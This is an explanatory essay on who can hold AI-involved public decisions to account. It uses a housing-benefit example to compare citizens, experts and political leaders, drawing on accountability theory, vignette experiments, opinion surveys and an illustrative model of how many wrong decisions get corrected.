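# Who Can Hold AI-Involved Decisions to Account: Comparing Citizens, Experts and Political Leaders

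## What is an account holder, and what does AI change?

Accountability means making those who use power explain what they did and face consequences if the explanation fails. An account holder is the person or body that can demand the explanation and judge it. This can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a regulator, or the person whom the decision affected. Public agencies and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a job. Sometimes the system decides alone, but more often it recommends or informs a decision that a human approves.

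Suppose a woman claims housing support. A model that a software company built for the benefits agency uses her records to calculate a payment of 410 euros a month. An official looks at the figure and confirms it, but she thinks the right amount is 560. Several people and organisations could press for an explanation of the difference. She could write to the agency or appeal to a tribunal. A claimants' association could collect similar cases. An ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) or the national audit office could look into the system, and a member of parliament could question the minister. They differ in what they may ask, how much of the answer they would understand, and what they could do about it.

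Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an "actor" must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later writing on AI adopts this definition. The actor is the account giver, here the agency and its staff, and the forum is the account holder.

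Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, calls the three phases of this process information, explanation and consequences. In the information phase, the agency would have to disclose which records the model used, how it arrived at 410 and what the official checked. In the explanation phase, the account holder asks why the model treated a one-off payment as regular income and why the official did not correct it. The account holder then passes judgement, and if it goes against the agency, consequences must be possible: back payment for the claimant (redress), a sanction, or a repair to the model.

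Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He also deliberately uses "consequences" rather than the narrower "sanctions". Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, yet they are good at getting wrongs put right. They often do this by reporting to parliament, which presses the minister, who then presses the head of the agency. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) applies the same division of roles to AI. An auditor may have the right to truthful answers, while a court has the power to punish a refusal. The claimant's account holder may therefore be several bodies acting in turn, and the process stops if any of them does nothing.

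The definition also excludes transparency and participation. If the agency publishes the model's code, it has been transparent, but nobody in particular has questioned it. If it consulted claimants before buying the software, that was participation rather than accountability, which comes after the decision.

Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, finds a weakness in Bovens's account, which describes established practices where both sides accept that somebody owes an explanation. With algorithms, they often do not agree on this. An agency might reply that it owes the claimant only a figure. Johnson does not conclude that the agency is unaccountable, because repeated demands for an explanation can create the expectation of one. On this view, the main thing algorithms lack is agreed standards. When a bridge collapses, investigators can compare each beam and calculation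 with accepted rules. Far fewer such rules exist for choosing training data or deciding when an official may rely on a score.

### Kinds of account holder

Bovens sorts accountability into five kinds according to who receives the account. Applied to the housing claim, they look like this:

| Kind | Who receives the account | What they might ask about the 410 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Ministers, legislators, parties, voters, the media | Will the minister defend a system that underpays people? |
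| Legal | Courts | Did the agency apply the law and follow its own procedure? |
| Administrative | Ombudsmen, audit offices, inspectors, supervisory authorities | How often is the model wrong, and does anyone check? |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Did the developers test the model to the standards of their trade? |
| Social | Clients, interest groups, charities, the wider public | Why are people in this situation getting less than they need? |

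Political leaders and courts are easy to place. Experts belong in two rows, since auditors and inspectors do administrative work while fellow engineers judge by professional standards. Citizens fit almost everywhere, because they are the social account holders when they organise or complain, they start many of the cases that courts hear, and they act through politicians when they vote. Regulators are also hard to place because they are expert bodies with legal powers and may answer to a minister. "Citizens", "experts" and "political leaders" are convenient labels, but a comparison between them has to specify which citizens it means and what powers they have.

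The kinds also differ in how strongly the account giver is obliged to answer. Courts and ministers can compel an agency to answer, which Bovens calls vertical accountability. Most ombudsmen and audit offices have few powers to enforce compliance, but they report to someone who has those powers, which Bovens calls diagonal accountability. Social accountability is horizontal, since the agency usually answers because it feels it should. Bovens leaves open whether citizen panels and interest groups are full account holders, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

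### Why anyone gives an account

Political scientists usually explain accountability through delegation. A principal hands a task to an agent and then checks the work, because the agent knows more about it and may drift from what the principal wanted. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, who in the housing case have passed part of the job to a software company. Each agent answers to the principal who delegated the task. Principals can check through "police patrols", which are routine inspections, or "fire alarms", which give affected people enough information and rights to complain when something goes wrong.

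Accountability based on delegation leaves out some people, such as the claimant, who did not appoint the software company and whose vote connects her only remotely to the agency. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, separates the accountability that an agent owes a principal from the accountability that anyone owes for wrongdoing, and shows how people misunderstand each other when they confuse the two. In an example Lechterman takes from earlier work, the World Bank is closely accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its projects affect. Similarly, a benefits agency could fully satisfy its minister and still owe the claimant an answer.

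Busuioc and Lodge (2016), in *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability*, think the delegation theory also predicts the wrong behaviour. It predicts that agents will avoid scrutiny and principals will pursue it, yet some agencies volunteer for scrutiny. The European Central Bank offered regular hearings of its president before a committee of the European Parliament although no rule required them. Account holders, meanwhile, may fail to read reports, ask questions or use their powers, which the literature calls forum drift. Busuioc and Lodge explain both behaviours by reputation. An agency gives an account when doing so makes it look competent to the audiences it depends on, and it may choose mild scrutiny to avoid harsher scrutiny. An account holder works hard when holding others to account is its main job, as it is for an ombudsman or a court of auditors, or when a scandal makes inaction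 embarrassing. Their companion article, *Reputation and accountability relationships* (2016), adds that the outcome depends on how much reputation both sides have at stake.

If this prediction holds for the housing claim, an audit office might pursue a small, steady underpayment for years, while a parliamentary committee would probably ignore it until newspapers covered it.

Busuioc and Lodge draw on case studies of European, Dutch, British and American agencies, none of them about AI, and their argument is a synthesis rather than a test. Legislative inattention doesn't clearly count against delegation theory, since a legislator who relies on fire alarms would also do nothing until one went off. The volunteering is harder to explain with that theory. The two accounts can both be partly true, since delegation can determine who has the right to ask, while reputation helps explain who bothers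 to.

### What AI does to each phase

Busuioc examines the three phases for decisions like the housing claim, where an algorithm informs a human official. Only humans can be account givers here, because software cannot have obligations or face consequences.

Account holders can struggle to get information about an AI model for three reasons. Some models, especially deep learning networks with many layers, learn from the data which patterns matter, and those patterns may mean nothing to people, including the designer. Some models are too big to understand, because nobody can follow thousands of interacting weights, even when all of them are disclosed. And some models are secret. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, is the usual example. Its maker did not release the method, and outsiders learned how its errors were distributed between black and white defendants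 only after ProPublica journalists compared its predictions with what the defendants later did.

This kind of secrecy comes from contracts and trade-secret law, and an agency could refuse to buy on those terms. Complexity is also partly a choice. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three input variables predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

AI makes decisions harder to explain. Engineers can explain a complex model by building a simpler one, but the simpler model only approximates the original and may rely on different variables. The claimant could therefore receive a clear and plausible explanation of a calculation that never took place. Designers also build value choices into a model, such as whether underpaying some people is worse than overpaying others, and people can only argue about such a choice if they know someone made it.

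The official may also have confirmed the 410 euros without checking the figure. Psychologists have documented automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendation. Busuioc also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people followed a risk score selectively, raising their predictions for black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants were lay people, though, not judges, and Busuioc concedes that researchers know surprisingly little about how such scores affect real officials. This is a serious gap because many safeguards depend on a person reviewing the machine's recommendation. As Busuioc read EU data protection law in 2020, its special protections applied only to decisions a machine makes alone, so a claim could lose them if an official quickly confirmed the result.

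Consequences such as redress depend on somebody first noticing a failure, and a claimant who cannot see how the model works may never suspect one. Without complaints, overseers are not alerted and the agency loses a chance to learn. Even a person who does object may not succeed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence in which the trial judge had referred to a COMPAS score, although neither the judge nor the defendant had seen how the score was calculated.

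Busuioc concludes that public bodies should not use secret or uninterpretable models where the stakes are high, and that managers who buy such tools remain responsible for them. Loi and Spielkamp put less emphasis on opacity, arguing that ordinary software causes the same trouble when an organisation delegates to it carelessly. They imagine a public-sector recruiter who ranks applicants with a rating tool. She is poorly trained, does not know that the tool is unsuitable for the post, and has a manager who expects her to use it and leaves no time for anything else. She can explain her reasons honestly, but they will be bad ones.

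This disagreement matters for the choice of account holder. If the main obstacle is mathematical, trained auditors have an advantage that courts and voters cannot match. If it is careless delegation, a tribunal or parliamentary committee can do much of the job without reading any code, by asking what training the official had and how long they spent on the file. Both obstacles are common in Busuioc's own cases.

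### Many hands and many eyes

Even after an account holder establishes that the 410 euros was wrong, it may struggle to find out whose fault it was. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands", because so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who is responsible for what. An account holder can respond in four ways. It can treat the agency as a single body, as courts often do. It can blame the minister, which is the usual political method. It can hold any member of the agency liable for the whole mistake, which is quick but mostly unjust. Or it can work out each person's share, which is the fairest method but also the most laborious.

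AI increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow a machine-learning system through its stages. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, others decide when it is accurate enough, and others monitor it in use. Many teams start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company trained, so part of the work happened elsewhere, before the benefits agency had thought of the project. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through all these stages as difficult but technically possible. But as Loi and Spielkamp point out, the public may have a legal right to answers from the agency and not from the developer.

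An agency faces the "problem of many eyes" when it answers to several account holders who want different things. A court may find the 410 euros lawful while the audit office finds the model wasteful and a claimants' group finds it cruel. Having more account holders may not mean that more errors are caught, because Busuioc and Lodge argue that account holders protect their reputations by specialising and avoiding one another's areas. An error outside all of those areas could go unnoticed.

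### The missing comparison

Busuioc and Lodge observe that most of the accountability literature examines the account giver and takes it for granted that account holders will do their job. Much of the discussion of AI also focuses on the account giver, with a long debate over whether developers, agencies or officials should answer for an algorithm. Johnson calls for far more attention to who should answer to whom. Loi and Spielkamp reviewed 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector and found that some call for what amounts to auditing. But they found too little clarity about what entitles an auditor to answers, or what the audit is for.

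Researchers who do study account holders tend to measure opinion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, tested which account holders citizens regard as legitimate. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China that measured how legitimate people find AI-involved decisions. Neither kind of experiment can show whether a tribunal, an auditor, a campaign or the claimant's member of parliament is more likely to recover her 150 euros a month, or to stop the model from underpaying the next person. Bovens noted in 2007 that there was little systematic comparative research on the effects of accountability arrangements, and there is still little on those who hold AI-involved decisions to account.

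## Whom do people want to hold AI decisions to account?

Wang and colleagues ran a vignette experiment with members of the Chinese public, who rated short descriptions of a situation while the researchers varied the details. The situation was much like the housing claim, with AI playing a part in a decision about welfare. The account giver could be the AI system itself, its developers, or the official who operated it. The account holder could be citizens, political leaders or experts. Combining the three options for each gave nine versions, which is called a 3 × 3 design.

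Each respondent read three versions. The researchers recruited 1,672 people and kept 978 for the analysis, which gave them about 2,900 sets of ratings. They measured perceived legitimacy by how far people trusted the arrangement, accepted it and thought it fair.

Respondents preferred officials as account givers, followed by developers and then the AI system. That ranking fits Busuioc's view that software cannot answer for a decision. (The article's abstract at one point mistakenly calls officials, developers and the AI system "account holders".)

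Versions in which citizens held the decision to account scored highest, 0.117 points above versions with political leaders and 0.183 points above versions with experts. Versions with experts scored slightly below those with political leaders, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Even the statistically significant gaps are very small. Cohen's d measures such gaps by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. Here it was 0.087 between citizens and political leaders and 0.134 between citizens and experts. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the versions with citizens would be higher than one from the versions with experts about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap. Against political leaders, it would be higher about 52 times in 100. The result is therefore weak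 support for any claim that the public demands citizen oversight of AI.

The ranking is also an average over the three account givers. People might want experts to question a developer but fellow citizens to question a benefits official. Wang and colleagues varied both the account holder and the account giver, and explored such interactions between them.

### The case for experts

Wang and colleagues had expected people to prefer experts. Stealth democracy, a well-known argument in political science, supports that expectation. The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in 2002 that many people do not want to be involved in politics. They dislike conflict and suspect politicians of serving themselves, so they would happily leave most decisions to competent people with nothing to gain. They want democratic control mainly as a fallback. If that is right,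 people should be glad to let experts question a benefits agency about its software, especially since most citizens could not understand the answer.

The experiment may have come out the other way for several reasons. The scenario gave respondents a personal stake in the decision, and someone who imagines depending on a welfare payment may want people in the same position to ask the questions. Respondents may also have seen the case as a matter of fairness, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Or they may have doubted that experts are independent. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of public consultations on AI, observes that the experts governments consult often work for the major AI suppliers or have ties to them. The experiment varied only who gave and who received the account, so it cannot separate these explanations, and respondents may have pictured different kinds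 of experts.

### How far the result travels

Respondents rated arrangements for a scenario in which nothing goes wrong, whereas most people start to care about accountability after a failure. If respondents had read that the agency underpaid thousands of claimants, they might have wanted someone with the power to punish it, or someone able to find the fault.

Another concern is that the researchers excluded 694 of the people they recruited, about four in ten. If those people differ even slightly from the rest in how they see officials or experts, the ranking could change, because the gaps are so narrow.

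All the respondents were also Chinese, and attitudes to government vary widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, and that North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

The closest comparison is a study from the Netherlands that did not involve AI. In *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?*, Brummel and de Blok (2024) ran a vignette experiment with a representative sample of 1,574 people. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Respondents saw a government organisation as more legitimate when it was accountable to citizens, but accountability to politicians made no difference.

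Citizens do better than politicians in both the Dutch and Chinese results. The two political systems are very different, so the Chinese finding is less likely to be a fluke. But Brummel and de Blok compared only social and political accountability, so their experiment did not test the more surprising half of the Chinese result, the low score for experts.

The pattern was much the same whether the decision favoured people or went against them, although those who lost out cared slightly more about accountability. This only partly eases the worry that the scenario contained no failure, because an unwelcome decision can still be correct.

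Dutch respondents may also have taken accountability to politicians for granted. Pérez Durán's *Accountability from the Perspective of the Forum* used a 2012 survey to compare 24 European countries on whether the government explains its decisions to voters and whether voters punish governing parties that do a bad job. On a combined scale from 0 to 10, the Netherlands came sixth with 6.33, while Sweden scored 7.13 and Italy 3.22. Where people already believe that politics works this way, a reminder that an agency answers to politicians may add little, so the same experiment could turn out differently in Italy.

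### What surveys elsewhere find

Surveys in the United States and Britain usually ask about AI in general and offer a list of possible overseers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, has polled Americans repeatedly, most recently for *AI Governance* in 2026. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults for RAND's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). Fox News polled American voters. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI* (2025).

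| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (US) | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Fathom (US) | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute (UK) | Who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely? | Independent regulator 58%, companies developing AI 58%, oversight committee with citizen involvement 30% to 48%, depending on the nation |
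| Fox News (US) | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Sargent and colleagues (US) | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | "None of the above" first, then multinational and public-private partnerships |

Independent experts come first in both American polls in the table that include them as an option. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on who should determine the path of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies close behind. Fathom and the Future of Life Institute both have a stake in how people see AI governance, but Gallup's figure for experts is almost the same as Fathom's.

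The size of the lead is harder to interpret. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), which drew on 2,036 interviews, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, well below the later figure of 71%. But the figure for technology companies also rose, from 50% to 61%. Either Americans became more confident in everyone or the question was asked differently.

Pollsters rarely offer citizens as an answer option. The British survey included an oversight committee with citizen involvement, but only 30% of people in England chose it. The figure was 32% in Scotland and Wales and 48% in Northern Ireland, though the samples were small and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Fathom found that Americans agree in principle that communities should have a say in AI decisions but rank this well below trust and accountability. Both findings are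 hard to reconcile with the Chinese experiment, in which citizens came first.

Small changes in a question can also reverse the answer. *Lost in Translation* describes a 2024 poll by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Canadian research centre, in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Asking about one body at a time tends to produce much higher figures than offering a list, because people choosing from a list have to weigh each body against the alternatives. A later Ada Lovelace Institute poll found that 89% of the British public supported an independent AI regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, but this does not mean that support had risen from 58%.

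Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

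Across all seven countries combined, people preferred government to firms by only about three percentage points. The preference for safety over innovation was roughly four times as large. Respondents thus cared far more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it, which is consistent with the tiny differences Wang and colleagues found between account holders.

The preference for government came from people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where they see the state as poorly equipped for complex technology. People favoured government when the AI was for policing or warfare, but had no clear preference when it was for the workplace. A ranking from a welfare scenario may therefore not hold for a company's hiring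 software.

The surveys and the Chinese experiment may differ simply because they ask about different jobs. Testing a model before release, writing rules for an industry and judging whether an agency treated a claimant fairly require different abilities. Someone could sensibly want experts to test models, government to write the rules and fellow citizens to judge fairness. None of these studies asked the same people about all three jobs, so this explanation is a guess. Still, the American polls don't show that people want experts to hear complaints about a housing payment, nor does the Chinese experiment show that they want citizens to inspect models.

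### Preference and performance

Public support may help an account holder do its job. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences. Sargent and colleagues expect the public to resist oversight by bodies it distrusts, even where the oversight is technically sound. Both arguments rest on earlier research, because the two surveys measured opinions, not compliance. In the housing case, the agency, not the public, has to comply, and its officials may not care which account holder the public prefers.

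Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen ran a conjoint experiment with public-sector decision-makers in Britain and the Netherlands to test whose demands they put first when several account holders want something from them. The consequences that the officials expected had the strongest effect. Officials could therefore put the demands of a court or a minister ahead of those of a claimants' association, even if most people regard the association as legitimate and trust the court or minister less.

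In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of the public, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

Officials also respond to things other than the power to punish. Schillemans and Aleksovska ran another experiment with administrative leaders in Denmark, on accountability without sanctions. The leaders' decisions depended partly on external incentives and partly on their relationship with the account holder. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* identifies two crucial parts of that relationship: whether the official sees the account holder as legitimate and as having expertise. Officials could see citizens as legitimate but lacking expertise. An official who believes that claimants do not understand the model may answer their questions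 politely without giving them much thought.

Wang and colleagues also question whether citizens, the group that came first in their own experiment, have the channels to demand an account and the skills to judge it. *Lost in Translation* compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and argues that policymakers are not really listening to what citizens tell them. A government that ignores comments it asked for probably won't pay more attention to complaints. In Britain, half the public told the Ada Lovelace Institute that decisions about AI do not represent their views and values, and only 27% felt that they do.

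People need to know that a model was used before they can apply any skill in assessing it, and many welfare claimants may not know. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that far fewer people had heard of AI that assesses welfare eligibility than of chatbots or driverless cars. Wang and colleagues therefore call for research into whether each kind of account holder could hold decisions to account in practice, and whether doing so would achieve anything.

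## What makes an account holder feasible and effective?

Wang and colleagues' call for research raises the separate questions of feasibility and effectiveness. An account holder is feasible if it has the mandate, information, skill, motive and resources to demand an explanation and judge it. It is effective if it gets wrong decisions found and corrected, leads to sanctions for those at fault, or stops the mistake from happening again. An audit office with full access to the benefits agency's model could spend a year examining it and publish a report that nobody acts on. A newspaper can't compel the agency to answer, but a front-page story might get the 410 euros corrected within a week.

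### Six tests of feasibility

| Test | Question | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Can the account holder require an answer? | The claimant may appeal against the amount but have no right to ask about the model |
| Information | Can it get the evidence to check the decision? | It needs her records, the calculation, and the results for similar people |
| Understanding | Can it make sense of that evidence? | Someone has to see that the model counted a one-off payment as regular income |
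| Motive | Does it have a reason to bother? | 150 euros a month means more to her than to a parliamentary committee |
| Independence | Can it criticise the account giver without suffering for it? | An auditor may hope for more work from the agency |
| Cost and time | Can it afford to act, and finish soon enough? | Her rent is due every month |

Mandates are easy to overestimate because an agency can have a duty that nobody outside it can enforce. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. Under that state's Responsible Use Framework, agencies should notify people whom AI may affect. But by its own terms the framework creates no enforceable right, so a claimant who never received a notice could not use it to demand one. The state's other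 rules are similar, in that duties that help the state track its own AI systems are in force, while AI-specific ways to challenge a decision and get it corrected are still advisory.

Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking four questions about any rule: who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision. An inventory of AI systems can help answer at most the first two. Their detailed findings cover only one state, and its plan sets dates for the missing protections. They checked whether complaint routes exist, not whether anyone gets results from them. A claimant without AI-specific rights may also still have an ordinary benefits appeal.

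Even a real right of appeal can be hard to use without information. In 2024, a US federal memorandum required agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal when they used AI. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

People can also receive an explanation without the evidence they need to check it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender turned her down for "insufficient credit history". She knows the reason but can't check whether the lender had the right records or how it treated similar applicants. Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system with different inputs. With that right, the housing claimant could remove the one-off payment from her record and see whether 410 euros becomes 560. The software company wouldn't have to show her any code.

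Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for those who obtained none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases end up in the sample, so it does not show how much giving people evidence would raise their chances. Some cases came from regulators' published enforcement actions and settlements, which are mostly successes by definition. Stewart was also the only coder, and counted a case as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that probably have a better case to begin with.

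In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to the algorithms but lost every time because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability. Evidence therefore doesn't help when the law offers no remedy. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: a person may get no reason, get a reason without evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face an appeal body with no clear standards, or win and find that nothing changes.

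Account holders need two kinds of skill when an official confirms a machine's recommendation. Busuioc distinguishes how the algorithm reached its output from what the official did with it. A data scientist might find the fault in the model but overlook that officials have only four minutes per file, while a tribunal judge might notice the time limit but not realize that the training data were unsuitable. Busuioc suggests that new bodies for AI audit, ethics and standards could work alongside courts, parliamentary committees and ombudsmen, which would help more with assessing the algorithm than with assessing how officials use it.

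Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc call an account holder's failure to use its powers "forum drift". From outside, it can look like a lack of skill or staff, but it needs a different remedy. More analysts would help a committee that wants to investigate and can't, but they would do little for one whose members gain nothing by investigating. Busuioc and Lodge would expect members to gain nothing whenever no reputation is at stake.

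*The agency of the forum* (Cech, 2021) examines what the account holder, as well as the account giver, can do at each step of the process. Cech developed this approach by comparing AMAS, a system of the Austrian public employment service, with EnerCoach, an energy accounting system. Because the approach is based on only two cases, it is better for finding weak points in an arrangement than for predicting which arrangement will work.

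It is particularly hard for an account holder to be independent when the account giver also writes the evidence. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) looks at assessment documents, in which developers describe and justify how they designed a system. Developers have most of the information about how their systems work, and an incentive not to investigate some of their effects. A regulator that reads only these documents depends on the developer for its facts. The article proposes making the regulator accountable too, by giving the public standing to contest both the developer's documents and the regulator's judgement. On this view, an account holder should be independent of the agency and its suppliers but answerable to the people it is supposed to protect.

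### Where the tests conflict

Few account holders pass all six tests, partly because an arrangement that helps with one can make another harder to pass. An auditor who has worked with the software company for years knows where to look for faults but may also want the next contract. A complete outsider does not have this conflict of interest but may spend months learning how the agency stores its records. The people with the power to investigate are also often not those with the strongest motive. The claimant cares most about her 150 euros but has the least power to investigate, while a parliamentary committee could summon the minister but has many other matters to deal with.

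*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two forms of legislative oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. Police patrols are expensive, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, because the legislature itself reads documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. With fire alarms, the legislature leaves the monitoring to citizens and interest groups, gives them standing to challenge decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to act together.

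Fire alarms take less effort from the legislature mainly because other people do the monitoring. They also rely on people hurt by a decision, who have a motive to complain. But if nobody notices an underpayment, nobody raises an alarm, whereas an inspector who samples files at random may still find it. Interest groups can also raise false alarms, and an agency that has to answer them has less time for its work.

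Sometimes the people a decision hurts can't hold anyone to account, because they have no way to impose consequences. Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an unequal world*, describes a second-best solution, surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts for them. Rubenstein argues that it has some advantages and needs its own standards, but is usually morally inferior to accountability that the affected people can enforce themselves.

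In the housing case, suppose a claimants' association takes up the woman's complaint, and the agency offers to repair the model if the association drops its demand for back payments. The association could reasonably accept, since thousands of future claimants would benefit. But the woman would lose the money she is owed, and she might have no vote in the association. A surrogate can provide the power that the person it represents lacks, but it may want something slightly different from what that person wants.

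### Five results

An effective account holder finds errors, gets wrong decisions corrected, gets anyone at fault sanctioned, changes what the agency does in future, and makes few false accusations. It may achieve some of these results without the others. For example, a tribunal can correct one payment without changing the model, and an audit can lead to a better model without repaying anyone.

Bovens offers three broader yardsticks. The democratic one is how far an arrangement lets elected bodies monitor officials and make them change their behavior. The constitutional one is how far it curbs the abuse of power. This requires an account holder with enough authority to uncover wrongdoing and strong enough sanctions to discourage it. The learning yardstick is how far it prompts agencies to reflect on their results and do better. Public scrutiny of one agency can also teach others what people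 expect of them.

An accountability arrangement can do well by one standard and badly by another. When judges strike down a rule, they may protect people from an overbearing government while overriding what elected legislators wanted. Strict democratic control can turn an agency into a "rule-obsessed" bureaucracy, and a heavy emphasis on preventing corruption can burden it with too many procedures. Bovens therefore worries about too much accountability as well as too little. He thinks any assessment depends on a prior view of how much control is enough.

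All three yardsticks measure how government works as a whole, and none directly measures whether the claimant gets her 150 euros a month, so corrected decisions need to be a separate item among the five results. False accusations also need to be a separate item, because a search for rare errors produces many of them. For example, if an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 are wrong, a check that flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones would flag 4,000 wrong decisions and 4,750 right ones (all figures are invented). More than half of the officials who have to defend a flagged decision would have done nothing wrong.

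Researchers have found it easier to measure how intensely account holders work than what they achieve. In *The Accountability Cube*, Brandsma and Schillemans (2013) rate each relationship between account giver and account holder on three dimensions: how much information the account holder receives, how much discussion follows, and how serious the possible consequences are. These roughly match the three phases of accountability. Rating each dimension as high or low gives eight combinations. A minister who receives long quarterly reports about the housing model and never discusses them scores high on information and consequences but low on discussion. A claimants' association might argue with the agency every week but receive little information and have no power to impose consequences.

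Brandsma and Schillemans applied the cube to Dutch and Danish civil servants involved in European decision-making. The cube helps identify where accountability is weak, but a high score doesn't prove that anyone benefits. A committee could question the agency for a day, threaten to cut its budget, and still miss the error in the model.

### A simple model of corrections

A rough calculation can connect feasibility to at least one result, the number of wrong decisions that someone corrects:

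Expected corrections = wrong decisions × chance the account holder looks × chance it detects the error × chance that someone acts on its finding

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. Mandate, motive and cost mostly affect whether an account holder looks, while information and understanding affect whether it detects the error. Whether anyone acts on the finding depends on the power behind it. Independence can matter at every step.

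Suppose the housing model underpays 5,000 people. The numbers in the table are invented and are not estimates of how real account holders perform.

| Account holder | Looks | Detects | Someone acts | Average corrections | What happens in a single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | 0.1 | 0.8 for this step and the next | Included | 400 | Usually between 360 and 440 |
| Audit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | All 5,000 (6% chance) or none |
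| Parliamentary inquiry | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 | All 5,000 (1.6% chance) or none |

One in ten of the underpaid people appeals, and 80% of those who appeal win, so appeals produce 400 corrections. The audit is less likely to succeed, but if it does, the agency recalculates every payment. If it fails, it corrects nothing, so its average of 300 corrections is never the actual result. Across 100 agencies with the same fault, appeals would help about 8% of the underpaid people at each, while audits would help all of them at about six agencies and none at the other 94.

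The narrow range for appeals assumes that each person's appeal succeeds or fails independently. But the same fault caused all the underpayments, so a tribunal that rejects the argument once may well reject it again. The outcome of appeals would then be less certain than the table suggests, though the average would stay the same.

Because the chances multiply, a single low one keeps the total low. Appeals would correct 500 decisions if everyone who appealed won, but 800 if twice as many people appealed and won as often as they do now. The inquiry does very well at every step except starting. If a scandal raised its chance of looking from 0.02 to 0.5, its average would rise from 81 to 2,025, the highest of the three. It would overtake appeals once that chance reached about 0.1. Forum drift can therefore matter more than any difference in expertise, and a ranking from quiet years may not hold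 after a scandal.

An account holder can also look often without looking carefully. In *Account-holding intensity*, Leidorf-Tidå and Brandsma criticise measures that count an account holder's powers or how often it acts but leave out the quality of its work. Their own measure combines frequency with diligence. In the model, more frequent scrutiny would raise the chance of looking, and more diligent scrutiny would raise the chance of detecting. An auditor who visits every year but reads only the summary scores 1 for looking and perhaps 0.1 for detecting.

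### What the model leaves out

The calculation counts a correction after six months the same as one after three years, although the woman has gone without 900 euros in the first case and 5,400 in the second. A back payment returns the money, but she may have lost her flat in the meantime.

It also treats all errors as equally serious. If the 400 people who won their appeals had each been missing 20 euros a month, appeals would return 8,000 euros a month. An inquiry that helped 81 people who were each missing 150 euros a month would return 12,150. People who lose more may be more likely to appeal, in which case appeals would compare better when measured by money returned than by the number of people helped. But the people who lose the most may also be ill, in debt or unable to read the letter, which could make them less likely to appeal.

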